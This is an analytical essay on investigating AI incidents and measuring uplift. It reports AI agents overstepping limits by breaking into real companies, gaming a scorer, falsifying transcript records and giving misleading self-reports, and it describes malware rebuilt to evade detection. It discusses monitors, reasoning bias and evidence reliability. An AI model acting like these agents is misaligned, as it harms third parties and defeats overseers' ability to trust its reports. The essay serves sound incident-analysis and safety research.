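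The aim is also specific to one task, while the access would be equally useful for other purposes. OpenAI's agents had administrator rights, write permissions and many keys. A criminal group with the same access could have held Hugging Face to ransom, and OpenAI expects attackers to start using groups of agents like these. Schneier suggests that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. People would have assumed a different aim, even if the same records had been stolen.

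Luck also affected how much damage was done, and the best evidence is how the four Claude incidents ended. Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out. Opus 4.7 lost access to its victim, and Opus 4.6 used up its token budget. Only the internal research model stopped on its own, and it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point. In the other three incidents, the total damage depended partly on when the run happened to end.

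A report can give the actual damage first and then separately estimate what could have happened, stating which condition it changed. For example, it could estimate what the same run would have done with another ten hours, which matters mainly to laboratories that will run more tests, or what the same access would have allowed with a criminal aim, which matters more to companies that have to defend themselves. Neither estimate belongs in the tally of actual damage, but for the Hugging Face incident I would give the second a lot of weight, because the agents did obtain the access and only the aim is hypothetical.

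Such an estimate depends heavily on its probabilities. Suppose an incident cost $200,000, and replays suggest that one run in 20 would have destroyed a database worth $40 million. The expected loss from running the same test again is about $2.2 million, 11 times the actual damage. If the true figure is one run in 200, the expected loss is only about $400,000. A report that calls an incident a narrow escape should therefore explain how the probability was estimated and how many replays support it.

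## What people could have done without the AI

A thief who steals $200,000 with an AI model's help might have stolen most of it without the model. In that case, the victim still lost $200,000, but the AI added much less than that to the loss. Counterfactual human capability is what the same actor, or a comparable person, could have achieved without the AI system, using the other tools available. Uplift is the difference the system makes to an actor's success, speed, cost or scale, compared with the best alternative.

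*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that leading AI organisations define "uplift" in contradictory ways. The research institute RAND has counted any gain in human performance from access to AI, while AISI looks at how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the word, but has applied it to the improvement from one model version to the next. A report that uses the term should therefore define it.

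### Compared with what?

Suppose a gang's AI agent gets into six clinics in a month, and investigators estimate what four alternatives would have achieved in the same time.

| Alternative | Clinics entered | Difference the agent made |
|---|---:|---:|
| The same gang, working by hand | 0 | +6 |
| The same gang with published attack tools | 4 | +2 |
| The same gang with another AI model that anyone can download | 5 | +1 |
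| A hired team of five skilled people | 8 | −2 |

Depending on the row used for comparison, the agent made all the difference, made hardly any, or was worse than the alternative. Uplift is measured against the best alternative the gang could really have used. If the gang couldn't afford the skilled team, that alternative is the other model, and the uplift from this agent is one clinic. The uplift from AI in general is two clinics, because that comparison excludes the other model too.

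The most useful row of the table depends on the reader. A developer deciding whether to release a model will want to know what it adds to the models already available. A legislator is more likely to care about what AI as a whole adds. Defenders will care most about the comparison with a skilled team, because it shows what level of attacker a small gang can now imitate.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the company's model, Beam, gave novices more help than Kimi K3 did in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The test had few participants and one significant outlier, and Reflection concluded only that neither model offers novices material uplift. Comparing two models can't establish that by itself, because both might help a great deal. That conclusion also requires a group without AI, or a fixed standard of what a workable plan contains.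 Reflection did have a list of 14 things that a sound protocol should include, but it did not test any of the plans in a laboratory.

How much an AI helps also depends on the actor. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states and similarly resourced groups may get less relative uplift than others because they are already highly capable, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. For example, raising a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4% quadruples it but adds only 0.3 percentage points, while raising an expert team's chance from 40% to 50% multiplies it by only 1.25 but adds ten points.

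### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework around this kind of comparison. They were writing about open-weight models. The marginal risk of these models is the extent to which they increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) lists the framework's six steps:

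1. Identify the threat.
2. Evaluate the existing risk without open models.
3. Consider the existing defences without open models.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk.
5. Assess how easily people can defend against the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For the clinics, the second step would be to count break-ins by gangs using published tools, and the third would be to find out how many such attacks the clinics already stop. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that most past studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. They thought disagreements about the dangers often arose because researchers had examined different steps. They also considered the marginal risk low in some cases, including the automated detection of software flaws. They wrote this in February 2024, and the evidence on agents described below makes that assessment a poor guide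 to the present.

A moving baseline weakens any marginal comparison. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run uplift studies, one of whom called this a "boiling frog" problem. If each of ten successive models adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, the total risk grows about 2.6-fold, yet every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk.

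A fixed baseline avoids this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk in a world where attackers get no significant benefit from AI, then calculates how much full use of AI would add. But such a world becomes harder to observe as more attackers use AI. A report could give both figures, since a release decision and a judgement about AI's total effect need different baselines.

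### The same odds, ten times as often

A simple formula shows how AI can add harm without making any single attack better:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose a gang has $10,000 to spend on attacks. AI takes over most of the work, which cuts the cost of an attack from $100 to $10, but each attack is no more likely to succeed.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---:|---:|
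| Cost per attempt | $100 | $10 |
| Attempts | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 2% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

The harm grows tenfold. An experiment that compared the success of single attempts, with and without AI, would find no uplift at all.

Cheaper attempts also put new victims at risk. An attack is worth trying only if the expected takings from a success exceed the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. With a 2% chance of success, this gang needs to expect more than $5,000 from a successful attack if each attempt costs $100, but only more than $500 if each costs $10. At the lower cost, a village dentist who could pay a $2,000 ransom becomes worth attacking. Anthropic likewise says in its September 2026 misuse report that AI makes "previously marginal targets viable" because it lowers attackers' costs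 while leaving the potential payoffs largely unchanged.

The tenfold figure is an upper limit in this example. It assumes the gang spends everything it saves on more attacks, the extra 900 targets are as weak and as valuable as the first 100, and the gang can handle 20 victims. If its two members can negotiate only eight ransoms before the stolen data loses its value, and only those victims suffer the full damage, the expected harm is closer to $400,000. People still do much of this work themselves in the operations Anthropic describes, so it may often limit the harm.

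### The off-the-shelf objection

Critics of Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, the espionage campaign of 2025, argued that AI had added little. Kevin Beaumont wrote that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". The argument has two stated premises and an unstated one:

- The campaign used techniques that were already available in published tools.
- Defenders already have ways to detect those techniques.
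- An attack is only as dangerous as its techniques.

If all three hold, the AI made little difference and defenders can carry on as before.

Anthropic more or less concedes the first premise, since its report describes an operation that relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. The Stack adds that software for connecting such tools to an AI model is also easy to find. The availability of that software makes the campaign easier to copy, but the software isn't an alternative to AI, because it needs a model to operate it.

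The second premise was probably sound for many of the tools in 2025, but it looks less secure now. In its September report, Anthropic describes GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Such a group used to have to spend time and labour getting around each new detection. But GTG-20006 wrote its own malware, so the case provides little evidence about whether defenders could have caught the published tools that GTG-1002 used.

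The argument fails at its third premise. Because the techniques are familiar, each attempt may be no more likely to succeed than before, but harm also depends on how many attempts attackers make. Another critic in The Stack's article, Daniel Card, complained that many organisations can't enforce decent passwords or update the servers they know about, and that attackers wreck them with simple scripts. Card meant this as a reason to worry less about AI. But if simple attacks already work on so many organisations, some vulnerable ones have probably escaped only because attackers hadn't got round to them.

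The reply to the objection rests on speed, scale and the lower skill required. The claim about speed needs care, because ordinary scanners have been able to check thousands of machines without AI for many years. But they can't read an unfamiliar result, decide what to try next or sort the stolen data by value. People did that work, and Jacob Klein of Anthropic estimated that GTG-1002 would have needed about ten of them. He told CyberScoop that the human operator could "scale themselves fairly dramatically". If one operator did the work of ten, a group of fixed size could run up to ten times as many operations, although checking Claude's false findings would have reduced the gain.

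GTG-1002 is weak evidence that AI lowers the skill an attack requires. Anthropic calls the group well resourced, and its people had the expertise to build the framework that controlled Claude. In 2025, Anthropic wrote only that less experienced groups could "potentially" do the same. The later cases are better evidence. GTG-50029, a lone activist, got inside at least 14 of 42 tracked targets, and two of GTG-10007's operators were undergraduates. But one of the undergraduates had interned at a security company, and Anthropic doesn't establish what the activist could do before using Claude.

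Jen Easterly asked which tasks in the GTG-1002 campaign AI had truly accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. The campaign contained no new technique, as critics said, but they were wrong to infer from this that it did not matter. How much AI added is still unknown, because nobody has published an estimate of what the same operators could have done with ordinary automation.

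### What threat reports can show

Company threat reports mostly describe attackers doing familiar things faster. In January 2025, Google's threat researchers wrote that attackers were getting more done with its Gemini models but not yet developing new capabilities. An OpenAI report from October 2025, quoted by The Stack, said attackers had used OpenAI's models for malware of "low-to-mid maturity", among other tasks. By November 2025, Google's researchers had also found experimental malware that used a language model to rewrite its own code while running.

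Anthropic makes the largest claims, in its September 2026 report. It tries to judge uplift by speed, scale and depth, and concludes that lone individuals ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. One criminal, GTG-50020, found a way into an AI vendor's systems and then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. GTG-10007's research on network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, so it would be too strong to say that case involved nothing new.

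These reports are all limited because a developer can see what an attacker did with its model, but would need an experiment to measure what the same attacker would have done without it. "Many skilled operators" is an expert's estimate of the latter, and Anthropic doesn't publish how it arrived at it. The company also chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical misuse, so their average uplift is probably higher than that of misuse in general.

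### Ten professionals and an agent

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents and people the same task in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. Penetration testers are security professionals whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report what they find. Ten of them, each paid $2,000, worked for up to ten hours on a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers also ran several AI agents, including two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, and counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work. They gave more points for findings that were technically harder or more serious.

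| Participant | Valid findings | Share of submissions that were valid | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 the researchers give for a professional. They also give a cost of $18 an hour for "certain" versions of ARTEMIS, which a reader could easily mistake for the cost of the second-place version. The $18 version came seventh of the 15 participants, still ahead of half the professionals.

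ARTEMIS looks excellent next to one professional but much weaker next to all ten, who together found 49 different flaws while its better version found nine. More copies of the agent might close some of that gap, but they may keep finding the same flaws. The agents and the people also missed things for different reasons. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS handled badly, but ARTEMIS got into an old server that the professionals' browsers refused to open.

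The test was easier than a real attack because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Real penetration tests also usually last longer, one or two weeks, and ten people are too few for firm statistics. The study did not measure uplift, since nobody worked with an agent's help, but its comparison of AI with a skilled person is useful for judging how capable an attacker with such an agent might be.

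Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that in NeuroGrid, a larger contest, 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. But the teams chose whether to use AI. If stronger hackers were more likely to build agents, they would have done better even without AI.

### Novices with a chatbot

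A randomised controlled trial removes that problem by assigning people to groups at random. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one run at RAND for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants were novices or had some technical background. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Everyone attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps.

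On the easiest attack, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants who finished by 5. Most of the estimates for finishing a whole attack were not statistically significant. If the two skill groups were about equal in size, roughly 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. With groups that small and about half the novices finishing, an 18-point difference is consistent with a true effect anywhere from slightly negative to about 40 points.

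Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. That is good evidence that AI did not make them easy, but it gives little information about smaller effects. If AI had doubled a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, a trial of this size would almost certainly have missed it.

Among people who finished an attack, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and the technical group was 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. These figures leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped weaker novices finish at all, their slow times would lower the average speed of novices with AI, and the trial would understate the gain. AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, perhaps because it taught them the basics or kept them from giving up.

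Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. The trial therefore measured the models together with their guardrails. An attacker who knew how to get around refusals, or had a model without them, might have gained more.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Human uplift trials began earlier in biology than in hacking. The first ones tested planning on paper. OpenAI's 2024 study of 100 people found at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant. RAND's study the same year gave some teams a language model and the internet, and others the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 study of this design, with 15 teams and no significant uplift (p = 0.64, which means that chance alone would often produce a difference that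 large). These early studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models they tested are several generations old.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Active Site, describes the largest trial with real laboratory work. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

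Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference is too small to be evidence that AI made anyone worse at the tasks. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Results on less demanding measures tended to favor AI. In growing cells, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without. After seeing the data, the researchers built a statistical model that pooled the tasks, and used it to estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a fivefold uplift for novices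 with those AI models, but it can't distinguish a modest uplift from none.

Written tasks showed much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code. The paper describes those with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this seems to be a ratio of odds. Average accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, which is roughly three and a half times as high. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports a similar result from AISI, in which AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus.

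These findings are compatible with Active Site's, because writing a good plan is only part of the work. Active Site's participants still had to handle cells and keep samples clean, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. The models also often gave them wrong genetic sequences, which a novice probably wouldn't notice. A report that cites "fourfold uplift" should therefore name the task as well as the model.

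### Why a trial ages quickly

The RAND researchers soon gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, instead of to people with chatbots (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. A person had to step in only when a process got stuck. Participants in the original trial had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

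The original trial came out on 28 May 2026 and the follow-up on 25 June. Anyone who read only the first would have concluded that AI gave novices little help with a complete attack, when publicly available agents could already carry out the whole exercise. The follow-up used newer models and had them act as agents instead of answering questions, so it doesn't show which change mattered more. One model built on progress that an earlier one had left behind, and the targets had no active defenders. Even so, the difference in results is far too large for these caveats to explain.

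AISI tracks how fast this is happening by the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured in the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. RAND's trial used models from August 2025 or earlier, so at that pace the length would have roughly quadrupled by the time the results came out, and newer models were exceeding the trend.

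Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that people also get better at using AI, so the same model might help the same novices more six months later. The available models can also change during a trial. Active Site's participants got GPT-5 two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. Rerunning a human trial for each new model is harder than rerunning an automated benchmark, because researchers have to recruit and pay new participants.

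A comparison group without AI also goes out of date. Active Site had to block the AI summaries in search engines to create an internet-only group, and few people now search that way. The uplift from one more model, compared with what an ordinary person already uses, may be shrinking even while the combined effect of AI grows.

An incident report that relies on a trial should state the models' dates, who took part, what the task was, what the control group could use, and whether safeguards were on. If the trial used much older models than the incident, a finding of no uplift is weak evidence that the attacker gained nothing. A finding of large uplift generally stays valid longer, because newer models are unlikely to be less capable.

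### When nobody chose to attack

All of these comparisons assume someone who wants to do harm. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face, so the agents did not make any attacker more successful. Without the agents, OpenAI's test would have led to no attempts and no harm. A skilled human team might well have managed the same intrusion, but no such team was trying, so that possibility does not change what caused the harm.

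What people could have done without the AI matters for judging how serious an incident was. In the Claude incidents of July 2026, the models got in by basic means such as weak passwords. A human amateur could probably have done the same, so the victims were already exposed and would have needed to fix those weaknesses anyway. OpenAI's agents combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws, which far fewer people could have done. Their intrusion is therefore more worrying as a sign of capability, even though nobody intended it.

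What people could have done without the AI also matters for defence. A company may have planned on the assumption that only a few expert groups could get through its systems, and that none of them had a reason to try. If an AI agent can attack those systems by accident, the company has to defend itself against expert-level intrusions even if it has nothing worth stealing.

Investigators of these incidents should also consider how a competent person would have behaved in the agent's place. In Lin and colleagues' study, neither the professionals nor the agents went outside the permitted network. But everyone had a written scope, and a researcher watched the agents constantly and could stop them, so the result doesn't apply to unattended tests. A professional whose practice target had vanished would presumably have asked the organisers what was wrong before breaking into another company. A laboratory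 could check this by giving professionals and agents the same unsolvable exercise on a simulated internet and comparing how often each group left the permitted scope.

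## How far the evidence can be trusted

Most evidence about AI incidents comes from records an AI company holds, and much of it is text the models themselves wrote. An investigator has to decide which source to believe when sources disagree, or how far to rely on the only one available.

The table ranks the sources roughly from most to least reliable for establishing what happened. The order depends mainly on how easily the model under investigation could have shaped each one.

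| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Network and system logs | Which machines connected, when, and under which account | Why, or whether a person or a model gave the commands |
| Victims' records | What an intruder read, copied or changed | Activity on systems that kept no logs, or what became of the data |
| Transcripts | The order of the model's actions and the results it received | Activity outside the recorded run, or whether every result is genuine |
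| Chain of thought | The reasons the model wrote down before acting | Reasons it didn't write down |
| Answers to later questions | How the model describes its conduct when someone asks | What it would have written if nobody had asked |
| Readings of internal activity | Hints of ideas that the text leaves out | A belief or motive, without other evidence |

Logs deserve the most trust because a separate machine usually writes them, but an intruder with enough access can change them. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the cluster it ran on. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the board, since it never saw one succeed in deleting a message and they had little reason to try. A second copy on a machine the agents couldn't reach would have shown whether they did.

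People can also misread a good record. Anthropic first wrote in its September assessment that its internal research model had broken into several neighbouring systems. Anthropic then corrected this to one, because the model had tried to break into the others but failed.

Evidence about motive needs a different ranking, because a network log contains almost nothing about motive. Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and later answers most, since researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure of resampling and of readings of internal activity, which are sensitive to technical choices. That preference is understandable, but Anthropic's own results show that a model's written explanation can be badly misleading. Anthropic also relied heavily on AI graders to classify the models' text. Of the graders' results, it trusts comparisons between two conditions most, because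 a grader that is too strict will probably be too strict in both.

### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

On 30 July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had written that the systems it found were part of a simulation. Anthropic concluded that Claude believed this, "arguably reasonably" given the prompt's false statement about internet access. It therefore considered attacking the systems consistent with Claude's task, though it criticised how far Mythos 5 went. The newest of the three models stopped on its own, which Anthropic took as a tentative sign that more advanced models behave better.

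Anthropic's weak step was to infer what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. It did so a week after starting its review, when it wanted to disclose quickly. Hugging Face had also published early, but its first notice left open whether the intrusion had affected customers, which Dubach calls the correct level of certainty for that stage. Anthropic could have been as quick and as cautious by reporting what the models wrote and leaving open what they believed.

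In September, Anthropic named two faults in the models, which were biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing) and recklessness (a tendency to continue a task even when this could cause harm). Mythos 5 showed both. Opus 4.7 was mainly reckless, because it recognised that its target was a real company but never checked whether it had permission. The internal research model showed biased reasoning but also some concern about real-world effects.

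The misconfiguration is still part of the explanation, because it let the models reach real companies. The revised diagnosis is about why the models then attacked those companies, and it no longer includes the suggestion that the models' mistake was reasonable.

The most important test compared Mythos 5 with itself. Researchers took the results that the model had received from its commands and showed them one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1%. It described the results as part of the simulation 72% of the time and ignored the question in the other 27%. (Three cases are 1% of about 270, so the researchers seem to have counted only some of the run's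 1,800 or more actions.)

Mythos 5 could evidently recognise signs of a real system when it saw them in isolation. But the gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question and nobody had asked the original model during the run. Leaving out the 27% of cases where the model did not address whether the system was real makes little difference, since it still called fewer than 2% of the rest real. The original model had also read a prompt saying it had no internet access, which was a good reason to expect a simulation at first.

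That reason should have weakened as the evidence built up. Suppose the prompt left a 5% chance that the internet was real, and each result was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten independent results, the odds would be

(0.05 / 0.95) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 54 to 1

in favour of a real internet, or about 98%. Real results are not fully independent, because one very elaborate simulation could explain them all, so a careful reasoner might move more slowly than this.

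Mythos 5 moved in the opposite direction. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might reached about 88% shortly after the model committed to uploading its malicious package, then fell to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the package went online. It rose again to about 40% after the model's working record was condensed for the second time, which suggests that the accumulated record had been lowering the share.

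The comparison is easier to interpret for the internal research model, because for part of its run its reasoning was aimed at working out whether the internet was real. That reasoning labelled 31% of the evidence from that period as real, while a separate copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece labelled 66% as real. The gap is smaller than for Mythos 5, but the direct question can't explain much of it.

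Anthropic did not find that Mythos 5 was knowingly dishonest, and it could not identify a single cause of the bias. It raises the possibility that its models learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many of their training environments really are simulations.

### What a model's answers are worth

Later answers depend heavily on how the researchers ask. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question, and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7% of cases. If a model gives two contradictory answers, at least one misreports its belief, but the answers alone don't show which.

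Opus 4.7 claimed to have authorisation in 75% of its first answers. When the researchers asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The follow-up questions may have made it consider something it had ignored, or they may have led it towards the answer the researchers seemed to want. A report that quotes a model's confession should therefore include the question that prompted it.

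Besides reading a model's text, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes words. One of Anthropic's tools, a natural language autoencoder, turns these numbers into a description in ordinary language. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the tool's description contained a signal that the surroundings were real. This hints at doubts the model didn't write down. But the tool's descriptions can include made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

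A test on the internal research model shows how little can be concluded from such readings. Researchers asked it 300 times whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 225 answers it said it would not, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The tool found a stable sign of rationalisation in ten of the 210, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If those were the other 15 answers, a sign that appears in about 5% of answers would be missing from all 15 about half the time by chance.

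An incident report can state that a model *wrote* that it was in a simulation. To claim that the model *believed* it, investigators need to show that the belief explains what the model did. Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5 did not show this, because stronger signs that the internet was real did little to change the model's actions.

The evidence that OpenAI's agents expected the scorer to check their methods is much stronger, because their actions fit what they wrote. OpenAI reports that some were still attacking Hugging Face days after they found the correct flag. An agent that didn't expect a check would have had good reason to submit the flag and stop.

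### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

An outside investigator can question a company's interpretation, provided the company shares enough of the record. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in July and August 2026 with Ryan Greenblatt, whom the report names as Redwood Research's chief scientist. They had about 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

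- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What were the key actions, and in what order?
- How did the agents reason, and how did this change?
- Did they take steps to conceal what they did?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and OpenAI's own response. Readers therefore can't use the report to clear OpenAI on any of these points.

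The conclusions would have been much weaker if the investigators had stopped after the planned two-day visit. They started with about 80 transcripts and had about 285 by the end of the second visit. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators warned in their drafts that the set might be missing important events, and OpenAI later checked and found that it covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI then supplied another 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the board. Some of these were also in the first set.

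The larger set changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification. In a two-day investigation, they would probably have described the agents' interest in tampering without discovering that some of the evidence was false.

There was too much text in the transcripts for people to read it all, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, the whole set would contain about two billion words, which would take one person around 65 years to read full-time at 250 words a minute.

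These AI readers made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, when an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, the AI reader didn't spell out that this was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. METR didn't notice the model lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have caught a lie. A useful check would be to have another developer's model read a random sample of the same transcripts, and have people examine every disagreement.

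Despite these weaknesses, the investigation challenged part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI's technical report presents the attack on Hugging Face mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked, because they could already produce the flags. OpenAI's blog post of the same day mentions both explanations. The difference matters to developers because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

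### How independent it was

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It also commented on drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role*, a post on a security blog, harshly criticizes these arrangements. (DFIR stands for digital forensics and incident response.) The post compares METR to an aircraft maker's lobbyist wearing a crash investigator's badge. It objects that OpenAI set the dates, assembled the data, hosted the investigators, supplied the credits and could redact the result. It also objects that the analysis relied on a model that took part in the incident, and that nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the work. It argues that proper forensics needs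 a documented chain of custody for the evidence and an analyst with no stake in the outcome.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt the company gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard templates, but a company can change them. METR reports that the instructions allowed the agents to use only one specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail, but readers can't check the wording.

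METR had conceded much of this in its report before the flyingpenguin post came out. The report describes the limited scope, the reliance on data supplied by OpenAI and the risk of using GPT-5.6 Sol. It also states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. METR argues that bringing in outsiders early is very useful and that OpenAI was forthcoming with data and answers.

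METR also admits to a non-financial conflict of interest. It depends on good working relations with AI companies, and its investigators worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. That worry influenced some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. I find this more troubling than the credits, which METR spent on reading OpenAI's data, because the risk of losing future invitations can influence a report even if the company never asks for a favourable one.

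The complaint about custody is also valid. The investigators could request data but couldn't collect it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. Their check of a random sample of messages suggested that the set of transcripts was nearly complete, but it can't show whether someone altered a transcript before handing it over.

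Other parts of the post go too far. METR wrote only that it wasn't confident of catching the model lying, but the post claims METR said it would probably have missed it. The post also accuses the report of going "with the grain" of OpenAI's own story, even though METR contradicted OpenAI's main account of the motive and described tampering with the records in much stronger terms than OpenAI did.

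### Falsified records

METR found clear evidence that agents had falsified the record of a command or its result in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it evaluated. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". That appears to contradict METR, which writes that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received and guesses that a scoring model would have read transcripts of the same kind.

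Both claims can be true if OpenAI means that no agent edited the log, because a transcript can accurately record a result that was already false. METR found no case in which an agent successfully changed an earlier entry, although that was a goal for many of them.

Both can also be true because there was no monitor to mislead. The scorer checked only for the right flag, and OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations. If so, OpenAI's statement is much less reassuring, since a monitor reading the same transcripts would presumably have received the false entries too.

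If OpenAI means its monitors would always have seen what really happened, its statement is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. OpenAI could resolve this by saying whether its graders and monitors use the same record that METR read. It should also say how it looked for tampering, since its claim covers only the attempts it observed.

The 7% is the share of transcripts that contain at least one falsified entry, not the share of the evidence that is false. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had 1,000 actions, and each of the 96 affected transcripts contained five false entries, only about 0.04% of the recorded actions would be false. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but successful tampering would, by design, be harder to find.

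The agents' chain of thought helped to expose the false entries in the record of actions, which normally counts as stronger evidence. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it, and some wrote openly that a test had worked. An investigator who finds a mismatch between the two sources should look for a third, preferably a log that the agent couldn't reach.

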